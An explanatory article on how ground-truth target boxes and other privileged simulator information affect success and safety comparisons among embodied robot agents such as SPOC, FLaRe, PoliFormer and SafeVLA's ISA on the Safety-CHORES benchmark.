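# Baselines given ground-truth target boxes in embodied AI, and how to use them in safety comparisons

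## What an embodied agent sees and what a ground-truth box adds

Embodied AI research studies agents that act through a body, usually a robot, in a physical space. Most training and much of the testing happens in simulators, where breaking objects costs nothing. A simulator also keeps an exact record of where every object is, and researchers sometimes give an agent part of that record. One example is a ground-truth target box, which is the exact rectangle around the target object in the camera image, as computed by the simulator. Scores for agents given these boxes often appear in the same table as scores for agents that had to find the object themselves. This difference is fairly easy to allow for when the table measures only task success, but much harder when it also measures safety.

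Take a household robot with the instruction "fetch a mug". Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPOC*, gave this kind of task to a simulated Stretch RE-1, a wheeled base with a telescoping arm that reaches out sideways. The robot carries two colour cameras at right angles to each other, one facing the direction of travel and one facing the arm. At each step the agent receives both images and the instruction, and picks one of 20 actions, such as moving the base 20 cm, turning by 6 or 30 degrees, shifting the arm by 2 or 10 cm, or picking up. It has no depth sensor, no GPS and no map. To succeed it must search the house, recognise a mug when one enters the picture, drive to a spot from which the arm can reach it, and grasp. (In the simulator the pickup action works if the object is within 6 cm of the gripper.)

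In the ground-truth version of the same episode, the simulator works out at every step where the mug appears in each camera image and gives the agent the corners of a rectangle around it. The house, mug, cameras and actions stay the same. The agent still has to find the right room, but when the mug is in view, the agent no longer has to recognise it.

### State, observation and privilege

The standard formal model of an agent that cannot observe everything about its environment is the partially observable Markov decision process. *FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) uses it for robots that follow written instructions, with separate state and observation spaces, S and O. The state holds everything that determines what happens next, such as the pose of every object and the layout of the rooms. The observation holds only what the robot's sensors return. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues,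 2025) makes the same split for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The agent draws its action aₜ from π(· | l, hₜ), where l is the instruction and hₜ is a recent history of images, body readings and past actions. The state sₜ is not an input, so the agent has to get any information it uses about the scene from hₜ.

Privileged information is information about the scene that the simulator provides but the agent's own sensors would not supply in deployment. An exact bounding box around a mug is privileged because no camera outputs one. A simulated depth map counts as privileged only if the real robot will not carry a depth camera.

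A real robot can instead use an estimated box, a rectangle drawn by an object detector, which is a program that locates and labels objects in images. The detector can miss the mug, put the box around a bowl, or draw it too loosely. Ehsani and colleagues trained one version of their agent with ground-truth boxes, which they label "GT Det", and replaced them with boxes from a detector named Detic for trials on a physical robot.

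A peer baseline is a comparison agent that has the same inputs as the method under test, while a privileged baseline receives information that the method does not. Zhang and colleagues include both in their main table, and their appendix describes the target boxes as "privileged information". In *PoliFormer*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call their own box-equipped agents "not comparable fairly with RGB-only models" (RGB means ordinary colour images). Hu and colleagues instead use "privileged" for baselines that had hand-written rewards during training.

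### What is in the rectangle

Ehsani and colleagues encode a box as five numbers per camera: the horizontal and vertical coordinates of two opposite corners, and the area. With two cameras, that adds only ten numbers per step, which the model processes together with the image and text features. If the target is in neither image, the coordinates are set to a dummy value of 1000 and the areas to zero. Zeng and colleagues use the same five quantities.

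The agent learns from these numbers whether the target is in view and which object it is, since the simulator has already matched the word "mug" to one particular object among the bottles and bowls. The corners give the target's direction relative to the camera, which is most of what the agent needs to steer. The area gives a rough idea of distance. An object of width W at distance Z appears about fW/Z wide in the image, where f is the camera's focal length, so halving the distance doubles the apparent width and quadruples the area. A growing rectangle therefore means the robot is getting closer. A single rectangle does not determine the distance, because a large mug far away and a small one nearby can fill the same rectangle.

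The dummy values are also informative. If the boxes are ground truth, dummy values mean that the mug is not in the picture, so the agent can turn away without checking again. If the boxes are estimated, the detector might have missed the mug.

The ten numbers leave out the rest of the scene, including the chair between the robot and the table, the wine glasses around the mug, any route to the target, and objects outside the two images. The agent can still pick up some of this from its cameras. Zeng and colleagues describe a navigator steered by boxes alone as very good at exploring and say that, once it observes a box, it "beelines towards it". Whether a beeline is safe depends almost entirely on things the box leaves out, which may help explain why boxes affect success and safety differently.

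### SPOC, FLaRe and PoliFormer

Three families of agent recur in the comparisons, and they differ mainly in how their developers trained them.

SPOC (Shortest Path Oracle Clone) learns by imitation. Ehsani and colleagues wrote planners that read the simulator's full state, compute a short path to the target and follow it. The agent, a transformer network, learns to predict the planner's next action from camera images, the instruction and its own past actions. The training data average about 90,000 episodes per task, drawn from a pool of nearly 200,000 computer-generated houses with some 41,000 3D objects. At test time, the standard SPOC agent has only its own sensors. The agent learned to look into rooms and turn back, although the planners always headed straight for the target. Variants differ in their image encoder (DINOv2 or SigLIP, two pretrained vision networks) and in their training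 vocabulary, where "S" stands for a set of 15 object categories and "L" for the full 863.

FLaRe takes a trained SPOC model and trains it further with reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts by trial and error and training strengthens whatever leads to reward. Hu and colleagues used a sparse reward, given only for completing the task. To keep training stable, they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value and made other changes. Dropping any one of these measures reduced success on the fetch task to zero. The reward did not penalise the robot for breaking things, and on the fetch task FLaRe averaged 10.0 collisions per episode with a success rate of 66.9%. When Hu and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each collision, the average fell to 3.1 and success barely changed, at 66.7%, so most of the earlier collisions seem not to have helped the robot reach its goal.

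Zeng and colleagues trained PoliFormer from scratch by reinforcement learning, without imitation, and used a more carefully shaped reward. Training ran for hundreds of millions of simulated steps, or about four and a half days on 32 GPUs. The standard version takes colour images and text, and its developers also built versions that take a box as well as the text or instead of it. PoliFormer navigates but does not pick things up, so it has entries for only one of the three tasks in the SafeVLA table.

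### Safety-CHORES

Ehsani and colleagues tested SPOC on CHORES, their benchmark of household chores. Zhang and colleagues adapted it into Safety-CHORES, which measures harm as well as success and has three tasks. In Safety-ObjNav, the robot must find a named object and drive up to it. In Safety-PickUp, it starts in front of a surface and must pick up a named object there. Safety-Fetch combines the two, as in the mug example. Episodes last at most 600 steps, and the test sets contain 200, 171 and 172 episodes respectively, in houses the agents did not see in training.

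During each episode the simulator checks for five kinds of hazard:

- **Corner.** The robot collides with something while in a confined spot. The check compares the number of reachable and unreachable map points around the robot.
- **Blind spot.** The robot hits an object that is in neither current image but was in a recent one.
- **Fragile collection.** The robot disturbs an object in a dense cluster of movable items, typically while reaching for something else.
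- **Critical point.** The robot's action dislodges something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table edge. To find such objects, the simulator gives each one a very small push (0.2 newtons, for example) and notes which ones shift.
- **Dangerous equipment.** The robot touches and disturbs something from a list of hazardous items, which includes gas and handsaws.

All five checks use the simulator's state, and a target box contains almost none of that information. It doesn't include a map of reachable points, a record of the chair that has just left the frame, or any indication of which objects would tip over if touched.

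### Success rate and cumulative cost

One of the benchmark's two metrics is success rate (SR), the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. Some papers count only episodes without any violation as successes. Zhang and colleagues do not, because they plot the spread of safety costs among successful episodes, which would be pointless if success required a cost of zero.

Cumulative cost (CC) counts the violations. For an episode τ of L steps and K types of constraint,

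CC(τ) = Σₖ Σₜ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ), with k running from 1 to K and t from 0 to L − 1.

Here cₖ is 1 if the action at step t violates constraint k, and 0 otherwise. If a violation spans several steps, as with a blind spot, cₖ is 1 only at the last of them. The reported figure is the average over all test episodes, and lower is safer.

An invented fetch episode, squeezed into nine steps, shows how the sum works:

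| Step t | What happens | Mug's box | Violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Robot drives forward, with a chair in view | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | Robot hits the wall in a narrow corner | none | corner | 1 |
| 2 | Robot repeats the move and hits it again | none | corner | 1 |
| 3 | Robot turns, and the chair leaves both images | none | none | 0 |
| 4 | Robot backs into the chair | none | blind spot | 1 |
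| 5 | Robot stops at a table with the mug in view | present | none | 0 |
| 6 | Arm knocks a glass off the edge, out of a cluster of glasses | present | fragile collection, critical point | 2 |
| 7 | Gripper closes on the mug | present | none | 0 |
| 8 | Robot ends the episode | present | none | 0 |

The episode has two corner violations and one each for blind spot, fragile collection and critical point, so CC = 5. It still counts as a success. Three of the five violations happened before the mug came into view, and the other two happened while its box was present and accurate. If the robot stands still until time runs out in a second episode, that episode fails with a cost of 0, and the averages over the two episodes are SR = 0.5 and CC = 2.5. Doing nothing is the easiest way to get a perfect safety score, so CC should always be read alongside SR.

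Every violation counts equally, whether the agent dislodges a knife or bumps into a wall. In Zhang and colleagues' breakdown for a SPOC agent, corners and blind spots account for about 12.5 of 13.3 violations per episode, while fragile collections, critical points and dangerous equipment together add less than one. So in practice, cumulative cost is mostly a count of collisions, and a difference of several points between two agents will usually reflect how they navigate more than how they handle fragile objects.

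### Training under a cost limit

SPOC, FLaRe and PoliFormer all learned without any of these costs. Zhang and colleagues built their own method, the integrated safety approach (ISA), on a constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs and limits to the usual model of states, actions and rewards. In plain words, the agent should earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays under a set limit. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗcᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i, where r is the reward, bᵢ is the limit, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. (CC itself has no such discount.)

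FLaRe applied a fixed penalty per collision and set no limit on the number of collisions. Constrained training instead sets a limit and adjusts the penalty to meet it. The penalty is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which changes after each round of training by α × (measured violations − limit), where α is the step size. It therefore rises while the agent is over the limit and falls when the agent is under it. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the level where FLaRe's violations had plateaued. For Safety-ObjNav that level was about 11.6 violations per episode, so the limit was about 2.3. With their step size of 0.035, an average of 10 violations would raise λ by about 0.27 in one update. They report that violations usually fell below the limit within roughly a million training steps.

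The limit applies to the average, so a single episode can go well past it. It also applies only during training, and nothing in the method stops a deployed robot mid-action. ISA and the FLaRe baseline start from the same SPOC model and use the same kind of camera images, so FLaRe is a peer baseline even though its training ignored safety. A SPOC agent with ground-truth boxes has an input that ISA lacks, and it was never trained on the cost signal that ISA used.

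## Finding out what each agent in a comparison was given

The row name of a boxed SPOC agent reveals its boxes but not its lack of safety training. Five questions usually bring out both kinds of difference, as long as the reader asks them of every row in the table, including the new method's own:

1. What is the information about: the target, the obstacles, the safety cost, or the conditions of the goal (where it is, or whether the robot has reached it)?
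2. Does the agent use it in training, at test time, or both?
3. How often does the simulator refresh it?
4. How exact is it?
5. Could a sensor on the real robot supply it?

How much information helps an agent can depend heavily on what it describes. In PointNav, a navigation task, the robot receives the coordinates of its destination, which Zeng and colleagues describe as privileged information. They note that large-scale reinforcement learning made a fairly simple network almost perfect at PointNav but brought no such breakthrough when the robot had to find an object by sight. In a safety comparison, exact obstacle shapes would directly help an agent avoid collisions, whereas a target box could help only indirectly.

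It is often not obvious whether a real robot's sensors could supply an input. Ehsani and colleagues give SPOC an "object-in-hand" reading, which tells the agent whether it is holding something. In the simulator this reading comes from the exact state, but they also implemented it on the physical robot, so it is an ordinary input. A real robot can also obtain object poses (positions and orientations), although no camera outputs them directly. When Zhang and colleagues moved a safety-trained policy to a real two-armed robot, they used a pose estimator to compute poses from camera images, and they kept the same processing steps in the simulator. A policy that takes poses is privileged only if they come from the simulator's exact state instead of from an estimator that uses images.

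Some simulator information never reaches an agent. The checks used to compute cumulative cost read the simulator's full state, and Zhang and colleagues also passed collision logs to GPT-4 to sort them into hazard types. Neither gives an agent privileged information, because the results go to the people scoring the test. If the same costs are also used in training, the audit should include them.

### How a box enters the network

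Ehsani and colleagues explain in their supplement how SPOC takes in a box. Each of the ten numbers (two corners and an area for each of two cameras) goes through these steps:

1. A sinusoidal encoding turns the number into a list of sines and cosines. In the usual form, a number x becomes sin(x/ω) and cos(x/ω) for a range of scales ω. With ω = 1, a shift of one pixel changes the angle by a full radian. With ω = 1,000, a shift across the whole 384-pixel width of the image changes it by only 0.38 radians. The list therefore carries both fine and rough position.
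2. A linear layer, whose weights the network learns in training, converts the list into a vector. Two standard operations follow: LayerNorm rescales the entries and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.
3. The network adds another learned vector that identifies the number, for example as the left edge in the arm camera's image. This keeps an edge from being mistaken for an area.
4. The results join the image and text features at the entrance to a transformer encoder, which combines everything into a summary of the current step.

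The image encoder turns each camera image into 84 patch features, or 168 for the pair, so the box is a small addition to the input. A second transformer then selects the action based on a window of 100 steps, so the agent can still use a box for a while after the mug has left the picture.

When the target is out of view, the dummy value of 1000 goes through the same encoding. No pixel coordinate in a 384 × 224 image can be that high, so the network can learn to associate the resulting pattern with an absent target. Each camera also gets only one box, although any mug in the house is a valid target if the instruction asks for a mug. If two mugs are in view, the code that draws the boxes has to choose one, which gives the agent a little extra help.

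Ehsani and colleagues encode ground-truth boxes and boxes from the Detic detector in the same way, so an auditor cannot tell from a diagram of the network whether an agent is privileged and has to find out where its boxes came from. An ordinary SPOC agent cannot use boxes supplied at test time because it lacks the learned layer in step 2, so researchers have to train a boxed version.

PoliFormer's developers went a step further. Zeng and colleagues built PoliFormer-BoxNav, which takes a box as its goal in place of a category name. Until a box appears, this agent explores without knowing whether it is looking for a bed or a mug. It does slightly worse than a version with both text and box, which Zeng and colleagues put down to its missing knowledge of where objects of a given type tend to be. In the simulator its boxes are ground truth. On physical robots, Detic and a vision-language model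 supplied them, and BoxNav could then look for a book with a particular title or follow a toy car. The same network is thus privileged in the first setting and not in the second. (It still benefits from whatever the detector learned in its own training, so "no privilege" does not mean "no help".)

### Exact information at test time

SPOC with GT Det has the most familiar kind of test-time privilege. The simulator gives the agent exact information about the target, updated at every step, while a real robot could have only an estimate. Privileged information about obstacles can be very different in these respects.

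*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a safety filter for VLAs that control a robot arm. The filter represents the gripper and each obstacle as ellipsoids. It changes each action the VLA proposes only as much as needed to keep the gripper's ellipsoid apart from the others, and it stops the arm if no safe action exists. Every object except the one the robot is supposed to touch counts as an obstacle, so the filter has to identify that object. It does this at each step using an attention head, a component of the VLA that weighs parts of the image by their relevance.

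One baseline compared with KNOWS uses ground-truth segmentation (the simulator's exact labelling of which pixels belong to which object) to place one obstacle ellipsoid at the start of the episode, and never updates it. In the hardest version of the test, an obstacle moves for 30 control steps, or 1.5 seconds, and then stops somewhere else, while the baseline's ellipsoid stays where it was. KNOWS, whose estimates are imperfect but current, does much better in this version. The baseline's information was exact at the start but may be badly wrong two seconds later, so an audit has to check both whether an agent's information was exact and whether it was updated.

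The baseline's name can also mislead. Park and colleagues call it "Naive" in their results table, which suggests a weak competitor, but in their abstract they describe an "oracle" that uses privileged simulator state to identify the target, which suggests an upper bound on performance. Both descriptions are partly accurate, because the baseline has exact information but uses it crudely. Park and colleagues built it to imitate earlier safety filters that queried a vision-language model once at the start of an episode. A real system could therefore supply something close to the baseline's input, but it would include the model's mistakes, which the baseline leaves out.

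The inputs to KNOWS also need checking. Besides the VLA's two colour images, its filter uses depth and known camera positions to place objects in space, which a calibrated depth camera could provide in a laboratory. Park and colleagues also used ground-truth ellipsoids to choose the attention head. They ran four episodes, one for each task in a suite that also appears in the evaluation, and recorded which heads attended to the right object while an exact filter prevented collisions. KNOWS therefore used privileged information before the test, though this probably gave it little advantage because it only affected the choice of one head.

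### Information used only in training

The term "privileged information" originally meant information available only during training. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced the term in *A New Learning Paradigm* (2009), where they described "learning using privileged information". In ordinary supervised learning, a program learns from pairs (x, y), such as a medical image and a diagnosis. In their version, it learns from triples (x, x*, y), where x* is extra information about the example, such as a pathologist's written comments on the image. At test time, the program receives only x. They compared x* to a teacher's explanations in class, which students don't have during an exam.

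Learning using privileged information means training with information that is unavailable at test time. A SPOC agent that still has ground-truth boxes at test time does not fit this definition. Robotics researchers now use "privileged" for both cases, so readers have to check whether an agent had the extra information at test time.

The variant labelled "HJ (GT cost)" in *ShieldVLA* (2026) is a clear case of training-time privilege, because it uses the simulator's exact safety cost in training but not at test time. Zhang and colleagues also trained ISA with exact costs. The push test for precariously placed objects relies on the simulator to put everything back afterwards, which no robot could do in a home. But the trained ISA agent never sees the results of such checks at test time.

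SPOC was trained to imitate privileged planners, which read the simulator's full state. Ehsani and colleagues had these planners go to the nearest valid target by walking distance. To pick up an object, a planner raises the arm to the object's height, extends it to the object's depth, turns the wrist and lowers the gripper until it touches the object.

The student can still be a peer of other camera-only agents, because it cannot keep the teacher's knowledge of any particular house. Suppose the teacher chooses action a in state s with probability π_T(a | l, s), where l is the instruction. The student sees only the history h. If it learns to predict the teacher's actions as well as possible, it ends up with

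π_S(a | l, h) = Σₛ P(s | l, h) π_T(a | l, s),

which is the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the states that would look the same to the student. Imagine a hallway with two doors and no mug in sight. If the mug was behind the left door in 70% of the training houses that looked like this, the student will go left 70% of the time, wherever the mug is in the house it is in now. It has learned something about houses in general, as any agent does in training. At test time, everything it knows about this house came through its own sensors.

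This training can still affect safety. A planner with the full state can reverse past a chair without looking at it, and a student that copies the manoeuvre may never have seen the chair. That might explain some of SPOC's blind-spot collisions, although nobody has tested it. Even if it does, SPOC would still be a peer, because the weakness would be in the training method.

The argument also depends on the test houses being new to the agent. Ehsani and colleagues split their houses 10:1:1 between training, validation and testing. Zeng and colleagues compare PoliFormer with Phone2Proc, whose developers fine-tuned it in 3D reconstructions of the rooms where they would test it. Phone2Proc had no map at test time, but after this fine-tuning P(s | l, h) would already favour the right layout. Zeng and colleagues rightly describe it as having privileged information about the environment. An agent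 that runs on its own sensors is a peer only if its training gave it no such information about the test houses.

### Where privilege hides

Row names don't reliably show what each agent was given. "Naive", for example, gives no hint of ground truth, though "GT det" does for readers who know the abbreviation. The row name "Poliformer" in the SafeVLA table could refer to a version of that agent that takes text, a box, or both. Zeng and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their own table by listing each agent's inputs in a separate column.

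Zhang and colleagues shade the privileged rows of their main table in orange. Copying the table into a spreadsheet or plain-text file removes the shading, and the boxed agents are then marked only by their unusually long names.

A paper's list of sensors may describe the benchmark rather than what each agent received. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues list two colour cameras and a text instruction as the observations in Safety-CHORES. The list omits the target boxes that two of their agents received. It also omits the object-in-hand reading, which SPOC's developers consider important for picking things up. If the evaluation code is public, its sensor list is better evidence because it determines what each agent receives.

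Elsewhere, the appendix sorts its comparisons into "fair" and "unfair". The fair group contains FLaRe and FLaRe-RS, which starts from the same model but subtracts safety costs from the reward. Both train for at least as many steps as ISA. The unfair group contains camera-only SPOC agents, which had no reinforcement learning, and also the agents given boxes. So "unfair" can mean that an agent had less training than ISA or more information, two differences that would tend to push its results in opposite directions.

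A citation can also leave out the privileged information an agent was given. Zhang and colleagues built on SPOC partly because, they say, its image encoders reach 85% "object detection accuracy with ground-truth labels". The PoliFormer paper reports 85.0% as SPOC's success rate on the navigation task when it has ground-truth boxes. This is very likely the same figure. If so, it is weak evidence of how well SPOC recognises objects, because the simulator identified the target for it.

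### The SafeVLA table, row by row

With these sources together, most of the audit of the SafeVLA table is straightforward.

| Row | Simulator information in training | Simulator information at test time | Compared with ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | planner actions (through SPOC), task success, exact safety costs | none | method under test |
| FLaRe | planner actions (through SPOC), task success | none | peer, trained without safety costs |
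| FLaRe-RS | planner actions (through SPOC), task success, exact safety costs | none | peer, the closest match |
| SPOC-DINOv2 | planner actions | none | peer, ISA's starting point |
| SPOC-SigLIP-S | planner actions | none | peer, different image encoder |
| SPOC-SigLIP-L | planner actions, from a larger dataset | none | peer, different encoder and more data |
| SPOC-SigLIP-S w/GT det | planner actions, probably target boxes | exact target boxes | privileged |
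| SPOC-SigLIP-L w/GT det | planner actions, probably target boxes | exact target boxes | privileged |
| PoliFormer | shaped reward | none | peer, Safety-ObjNav only |

"None" here means nothing beyond what the robot's own sensors could supply, so an object-in-hand reading would not count as extra information. The appendix lets readers identify the privileged rows without the colours, because Zhang and colleagues say that two models received bounding boxes for target objects, and exactly two row names end in "w/GT det". The PoliFormer row must therefore be the version without boxes.

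It is less clear how the boxed agents learned to use their boxes. Neither the March 2025 version of the paper nor the current one describes their training. The row names follow the labels that Ehsani and colleagues used, so these are probably SPOC models trained with ground-truth boxes from the start. Either way, each matched pair in the table compares two networks with different training, not one network with the box input switched on or off, so some of the gap between them may come from the training rather than the boxes.

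## Measuring what target boxes do to task success

To measure how a target box affects task success, researchers compare agents with and without it that ideally share the same architecture, training data and test episodes. Some of the difference in success may still be due to chance, because the agents are trained separately and two runs of the same training recipe rarely produce equally good agents. A single trained agent's score also varies between evaluations. Zeng and colleagues ran the camera-only PoliFormer 16 times on the same 200 navigation episodes, with randomly sampled actions and randomly altered images. It averaged 82.5% success with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the 85.5% in their main table came from a fairly lucky run.

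Running both agents on the same episodes removes some of the noise. Suppose the boxed agent alone completes b of the N episodes, and the other agent alone completes c. The gain from the box is then (b − c)/N, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N. Papers usually publish only the totals, which give b − c but not b + c. On object navigation, for example, the camera-only SPOC agent completed 110 of 200 episodes and the boxed one completed 170. The boxed agent may have gained 60 episodes and lost none, or gained 90 and lost 30. The standard error is 3.2 points in the first case and 5.0 in the second. The 30-point gain is too large to be noise in either case, but a 5-point gain with standard errors of this size could be.

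It is also easy to compare the wrong rows of a results table. Zeng and colleagues list SPOC at 57.0% without boxes and 85.0% with them, a gain of 28 points. According to Ehsani and colleagues, the 57.0% agent was trained only on object navigation, while the 85.0% agent was trained on four tasks. The camera-only agent trained on all four tasks scored 55.0%, so the gain with matched training is 30 points. A two-point error matters little here, but it could reverse a small effect.

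### SPOC with and without boxes

Ehsani and colleagues tested both four-task agents on CHORES-S, which uses the small set of target categories, and CHORES-L, which uses the full set. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | CHORES-S, cameras only | CHORES-S, exact boxes | Gain | CHORES-L, cameras only | CHORES-L, exact boxes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object navigation | 55.0 | 85.0 | +30.0 | 33.7 | 83.9 | +50.2 |
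| Pick up | 90.1 | 91.2 | +1.1 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| Fetch | 14.0 | 47.3 | +33.3 | 10.6 | 48.6 | +38.0 |
| Room visit | 40.5 | 36.7 | −3.8 | 35.0 | 42.0 | +7.0 |

In the room-visit task, the robot has to visit every room in the house and signal each time it has seen a new one. The task is a useful control because it has no target object, so a target box should make no difference. Yet the two measured differences are −3.8 and +7.0 points. Differences of this size can evidently come from separate training runs and small test sets. The gains on the pick-up task are smaller, so they are not evidence that boxes help there. Ehsani and colleagues expected little gain on that task because the robot starts facing the object.

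Boxes raise success on the fetch task by about as much as on navigation, but the agent given boxes still fails to fetch the object more than half the time. If finding and grasping were independent steps with the success rates in the table, it would succeed in about 78% of episodes on CHORES-S (0.850 × 0.912). One reason for the shortfall is that navigation only requires the robot to stop within 2 metres of the target with the target in view, but fetching requires it to get the object within reach of its arm. Navigation targets also include beds and sofas, while fetch targets are all small enough to pick up and probably harder to bring into view. Ehsani and colleagues also found that 29% of pickups in the fetch task failed even with the robot near the object, mostly because the arm knocked it over or the gripper stopped slightly short, and a box does little to prevent either mistake.

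The boxed agent also searches differently. In the fetch task on CHORES-S, the average share of rooms visited rose from 49.3% to 61.6%, and in navigation on CHORES-L it rose from 53.7% to 64.0%. A likely explanation is that the camera-only agent ends some episodes early at the wrong object, while the boxed agent keeps looking. (The extra travel also gives it more opportunity to hit things.)

The agent given target boxes is no more efficient in the episodes where it succeeds. Ehsani and colleagues also report success weighted by episode length, which scores each success as the planner's number of steps divided by the agent's, capped at 1. On CHORES-S navigation, this score rose from 42.2 to 61.4 with target boxes. Dividing it by the success rate gives the average efficiency of successful episodes, which fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.72. The agent with boxes probably completes more of the long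 searches, which offer more chances for detours.

### Whether perception was the problem

Ehsani and colleagues conclude that "perception errors, not exploration failures" cause most of SPOC's failures. Several of their results support this. Going from 15 categories to 863 makes objects harder to recognise without making houses harder to search, and it lowered navigation success by 21.3 points for the camera-only agent but only 1.1 for the agent given target boxes. Replacing an older CLIP image encoder with SigLIP raised navigation success from 19.6% to 55.0%. When they trained an agent to imitate planners that search room by room, instead of planners that head straight for the target, success fell from 57.0% to 46.5%. If poor exploration had been the main weakness, one would expect imitating the searching planners to work better.

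However, a gain from boxes does not rule out poor exploration, because boxes change how the agent explores. A better test is to vary how much exploration an episode requires. Zeng and colleagues did this with three sets of 2,000 navigation episodes, grouped by the length of the planner's path from the starting point to the target. The figures are again success rates in percent.

| Agent | 1–3 m | Over 3 m | Over 10 m |
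|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, cameras only | 62.9 | 48.2 | 34.1 |
| SPOC, exact boxes | 90.3 | 78.7 | 70.6 |
| PoliFormer, cameras only | 89.0 | 82.6 | 72.3 |
| PoliFormer, exact boxes | 98.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |

When the target is within 3 metres, the robot barely has to explore, but camera-only SPOC still fails 37% of the time. Exact boxes remove about three quarters of those failures, which is good evidence of a recognition problem. At over 10 metres they remove 55%, and the boxed agent still fails in 29% of episodes, three times as often as at short range. So the conclusion holds for SPOC at every distance, but less strongly when the search is long. (The SPOC rows may pair a one-task agent with a four-task agent, as in Zeng and colleagues' main table, but an error of about two points would not change this.)

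For PoliFormer, the conclusion holds clearly only at short range. Exact boxes remove 83% of its failures within 3 metres but only about half in the other two sets. Zeng and colleagues also attribute its short-range failures to recognition, and they see an additional exploration problem at long range.

PoliFormer also casts doubt on what "perception" means in this argument. It uses a frozen DINOv2 image encoder, which training leaves unchanged. PoliFormer reached 85.5% on CHORES-S navigation, while SPOC scored only 47.5% with a DINOv2 encoder, less than with SigLIP. The two DINOv2 encoders may differ in size, but the comparison suggests that the image features contained enough information to recognise most targets and that SPOC had not learned to use them well. Training SPOC on 2.3 million demonstrations of the same kind, instead of 100,000, did not fix this; it averaged 56.7% over 16 runs.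 Zeng and colleagues suspect that the planners' demonstrations contain too few examples of recovering from errors, a skill that agents practise often in reinforcement learning. Ehsani and colleagues may therefore be right about where SPOC failed, but a better object detector was not the only way to fix the problem.

### What boxes add to a stronger agent

Zeng and colleagues tested PoliFormer with and without exact boxes on CHORES-S and on three benchmarks with LoCoBot, another wheeled robot.

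| Benchmark | Episodes | Text | Text and box | Box only (BoxNav) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORES-S | 200 | 85.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 |
| ProcTHOR-10k | 1,500 | 82.4 | 90.4 | 87.4 |
| ArchitecTHOR | 1,200 | 68.3 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| AI2-iTHOR | 800 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 92.1 |

Adding a box to the text raises success by between 8.0 and 13.6 points. On CHORES-S the gain is 10 points, or 13 if the camera-only score is the average of the 16 runs, compared with a gain of 30 for SPOC. Ground-truth boxes help an agent much less if it already recognises most targets, so their value depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. More inputs do not always help, as BoxNav outperforms the version with text and box on ArchitecTHOR. That benchmark has only five scenes, so this result may not generalise to other houses.

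In 2023, SPOC reached 85.0% success on CHORES-S navigation when given ground-truth target boxes. Within a year, PoliFormer matched that using only camera images and text. Other agents without boxes have since done the same, including FLaRe, which Hu and colleagues built by training SPOC further with reinforcement learning. These results suggest that 85.0% is probably not the best that an agent with perfect detection could achieve.

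*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method called VLLR. It adds a small reward for choosing actions confidently. Before the main training, a vision-language model estimates the robot's progress from its images, and these estimates give the network that predicts future reward a better starting point. The table compares the success rates that Yong and colleagues report for both agents with those of boxed SPOC.

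| Task | SPOC, exact boxes | FLaRe, cameras only | VLLR, cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object navigation | 85.0 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| Pick up | 91.2 | 91.8 | 97.0 |
| Fetch | 47.3 | 65.2 | 70.7 |

The navigation scores are too close to rank with much confidence, given how much PoliFormer's score varied between runs. The fetch results are much clearer. Reinforcement learning raised SPOC's success from 14.0% to 65.2% or more, while exact boxes raised it to only 47.3%. This makes sense if much of the remaining difficulty is in positioning the robot and moving the arm, where trial and error can help more than a target box.

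VLLR uses privileged information in training, because a language model plans its subgoals from a description of the whole house, including rooms and objects. Yong and colleagues nevertheless say that their gain does not rely on "privileged environment annotations". At test time, VLLR has only its two cameras and the instruction, so it is a fair comparison for other camera-only agents. Yong and colleagues do not report a version with boxes, so it is unclear how much exact boxes would still help.

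### Splitting the shortfall

Matched pairs can also show how much of an agent's failure rate is due to its object detector. Suppose an agent succeeds in G percent of episodes with ground-truth boxes and E percent with estimated boxes. Its shortfall from 100% then has two parts:

100 − E = (G − E) + (100 − G).

The first part, G − E, is the shortfall caused by the detector. The second, 100 − G, is the shortfall that remains even with exact boxes, from causes such as unexplored rooms and failed grasps. A perfect score is a reasonable reference point on CHORES because Ehsani and colleagues discarded any task their planner could not complete.

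With ground-truth boxes, SPOC's success rate on CHORES-S navigation (G) is 85.0%, so it still fails 15.0% of the time. Ehsani and colleagues measured success with estimated boxes only on a physical robot, which completed 15 of 18 navigation trials (83.3%) using boxes from the Detic detector. Taken at face value, detector errors lower success by only 1.7 points.

That figure is unreliable because G comes from 200 simulated houses, while E comes from one six-room apartment with six kinds of target. The difference therefore combines the effect of the detector with the effect of leaving the simulator. E is also based on only 18 trials. With 15 successes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 94%, so the detector's share could be anywhere between −9 and 24 points even if the two settings were equally hard. To get a usable number, researchers would have to run Detic on the simulated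 images from the same 200 episodes.

The physical trials are better evidence that estimated boxes help at all. Without Detic, SPOC completed 9 of the 18 navigation trials. With Detic, its success rose from 1 in 9 to 4 in 9 on the fetch task and stayed at 7 in 15 on the pick-up task. PoliFormer gained much less from the same detector, completing 16 of 18 navigation trials with it and 15 without it.

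A camera-only agent has no separate detector, but the same subtraction shows how much exact boxes would raise its score. On CHORES-S navigation, camera-only SPOC falls 45.0 points short of a perfect score, and exact boxes recover 30.0 of them. On CHORES-L, they recover 50.2 of 66.3 points. The remaining shortfalls are almost the same, at 15.0 and 16.1 points, as one would expect if they have little to do with recognising objects.

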